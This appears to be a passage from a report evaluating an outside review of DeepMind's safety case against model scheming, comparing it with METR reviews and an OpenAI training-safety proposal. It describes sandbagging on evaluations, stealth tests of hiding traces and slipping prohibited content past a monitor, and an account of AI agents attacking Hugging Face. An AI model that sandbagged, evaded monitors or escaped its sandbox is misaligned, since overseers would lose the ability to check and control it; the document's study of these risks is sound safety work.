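The text of the safety case mostly discusses severe harm "via scheming", while the top claim in its diagram covers severe harm of any kind. The paper doesn't reproduce any comments from DeepMind on the draft. As the reviewers understood it, though, DeepMind chose the broader wording deliberately because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

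The broader claim makes the accidents more relevant, because DeepMind has to explain why its oversight would catch a mistake like CrowdStrike's. If the claim were only about scheming, DeepMind could treat CrowdStrike as a different kind of risk and deal with it in another safety case.

DeepMind has a better answer to the third counter-case, which objects that the safety case relies only on product tests and provides no assurance about the organization behind the product. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes some of what is missing. A group outside the development team runs tests on data that the developers haven't used, and external groups look for blind spots in models with important new capabilities. This doesn't establish how Google oversees the model's work inside the company, but it means some of the gaps are in the safety case and not necessarily in Google's practice.

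### What the tests supported

The reviewers separated what the model did in the tests from what it could do in use. This is the distinction between a measured claim and a useful one, and their verdicts get weaker in the step from one to the other:

| Claim | Support for the claim about stealth | Support for the claim about awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests represent the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
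| The model did poorly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability in deployment | Weak | Weak |

The eleven tests of awareness provide less evidence than eleven independent tests would, because nine of them require the model to notice that it can't complete a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers count the eleven as about three distinct tests. A model that understands its situation could also fail because it is bad at using tools or gives up too early.

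The reviewers found two of the five stealth tests valuable. In one, the model has to do something forbidden and then remove the traces, and in the other it has to phrase prohibited content so that a monitor doesn't recognize it. Gemini's poor results on these are evidence that it lacks some of the skills that scheming would require. Another test measures whether a model can influence people's decisions without being caught. Models succeeded 35–56% of the time in DeepMind's own results, though the reviewers think this test measures persuasion more than stealth.

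Sandbagging is a serious problem for all the tests, because a model that recognized a test and hid its abilities would score as low as a model without them. Hiding them takes some awareness and stealth, the abilities the tests are supposed to rule out. The reviewers list the "absence of a proof" against sandbagging among the gaps. Proof is a lot to ask for, but DeepMind could have tried to elicit hidden abilities and then estimated how much sandbagging could change the result.

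The two people who weighed this evidence used the ideas behind confirmation measures but reported no scores. They thought the probabilities would be too subjective, and that the tests overlapped too much for anyone to combine the scores properly. More exact scores would also not have settled the main dispute, which was whether the tests resemble deployment. They valued having to look at the evidence from several directions, but said the outputs were "not directly useful". They recommend the exercise to other reviewers only if there is time.

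The team didn't try to calculate confidence in the top claim, because they had concluded that the argument wasn't sound.

### Can a theory cover something nobody designed?

The design theory for seven processors works because engineers chose the mechanism and can describe it. DeepMind would have difficulty replacing Theory 1 with a theory of that kind. Gemini's developers chose a training method rather than the mechanism itself, and training set the billions of numbers that determine what the model does. Gemini has no document equivalent to the brake controller's low-level requirements, so a reviewer can't check the model against one.

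Bloomfield and Rushby similarly argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that critical components require a nearly complete understanding of how they behave, and that this is infeasible for systems that learn. The reviewers cite that work to support their claim that tests of a model's behaviour can't by themselves justify a high-stakes deployment, partly because it is difficult to show a one-in-a-billion failure rate by testing.

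The best reply is that a theory doesn't have to describe the inside of the model. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommend guarding the learned system with simpler systems around it, and many of those can have ordinary design theories. In the reviewers' 11-component system model, engineers design the permissions, logs and access to tools in the usual way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company, another leading AI developer, now cuts its training computers off from the internet. Network specialists know how to review the claim "No message can leave this network", whatever happens inside the model.

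That page also explains why OpenAI changed its practice. In July 2026, its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely only on sandboxes (isolated environments for running untrusted software). The April review had described a pathway in which a researcher accidentally gives an agent in a test sandbox too much access, and had listed stealth as helpful but not necessary there. The attack is a good reason to include the sandbox in the system model, though it doesn't settle whether stealth is necessary for severe harm.

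Guards work less well once people start using the model. A simple program can block an internet connection, but it can't judge whether a change to Google's code subtly weakens a safety test, because that requires understanding the code. The guard would probably have to be another language model, which would also lack a design theory and might have the same blind spots. OpenAI says it depends more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and that alignment (whether a model reliably behaves as its developers intend) becomes more important as the model gains access. So conventional design theories are strongest while the model is isolated, and they cover less of the argument as more people depend on the model.

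### Other ways to divide the work

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several reports in which the AI company Anthropic assesses the risks from its own models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided unredacted drafts and other materials. METR's later reviews first summarize Anthropic's case, then assess separately whether the report contains the right information and whether its reasoning is good. Each review covers one type of risk.

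In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed only one section of a report, which covered whether Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought its sample was too small and its answer options too coarse. METR also found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no", a mistake that readers can miss if they see only the total.

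METR relied partly on its own tests of the model, and said it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. Reviewers may therefore give different answers about the same report depending on whether they check that the conclusion follows from the evidence or that it is true, and a decision maker needs to know which of these a reviewer checked.

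OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) would require structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The proposal divides the work by safeguards and responsibilities, with sections on technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The proposal does not cover deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

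Under the proposal, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could stop the training run, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of the run would also be accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews.

| | How the work is divided | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the DeepMind case | System model, risk pathways, theory and evidence | Six outsiders using published documents |
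| METR's reviews | One type of risk at a time, then information and reasoning | Outsiders with some confidential material |
| OpenAI's proposal | Safeguards, operations and incidents | Senior managers, each with a veto |

Separate vetoes are useful if each manager examines something different. If all the managers read the same summary, their vetoes may give no more protection than the shared review of the Nimrod did. Outsiders are less likely to share the company's assumptions, but those in the first row lacked much of the information they needed.

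### Would separate theories have helped?

The DeepMind review can't show whether a case with separate theories is easier to review than a single argument, because DeepMind's case was a single argument and nobody reviewed it by another method.

It is also hard to tell how much Assurance 2.0 contributed. Between them, the reviewers had already raised many of the concerns they later developed in their first individual readings. Studying the method the week before may have helped, but the reviewers say that people with more experience of AI and safety work found problems more easily. A few good points from those first readings did not appear in the structured work. One was that the case treats scheming as something a model either can or can't do, when a model might be able to do it some of the time.

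Searching for a theory seems to have been productive. Once the reviewers wrote Theory 1 as a single sentence, they could look for counterexamples and check whether the cited papers supported it. If DeepMind had published it as a separate theory, specialists in insider threats could have challenged it without reading about language models, and they might have started with rogue traders instead of software accidents.

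The strongest argument for trying this is that it could save review time. DeepMind meant its case to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months. The review took three months and produced only a first response. Even if it had begun the day DeepMind published the case, only about a month would have remained to use the results. If reviewers had already accepted a theory of what scheming requires, they could have spent those three months on the new model's tests and on how Google was using the model. They would still have had to check that the theory's conditions held each time Google put the model to a new use, including whether oversight was as strong as the theory assumed.
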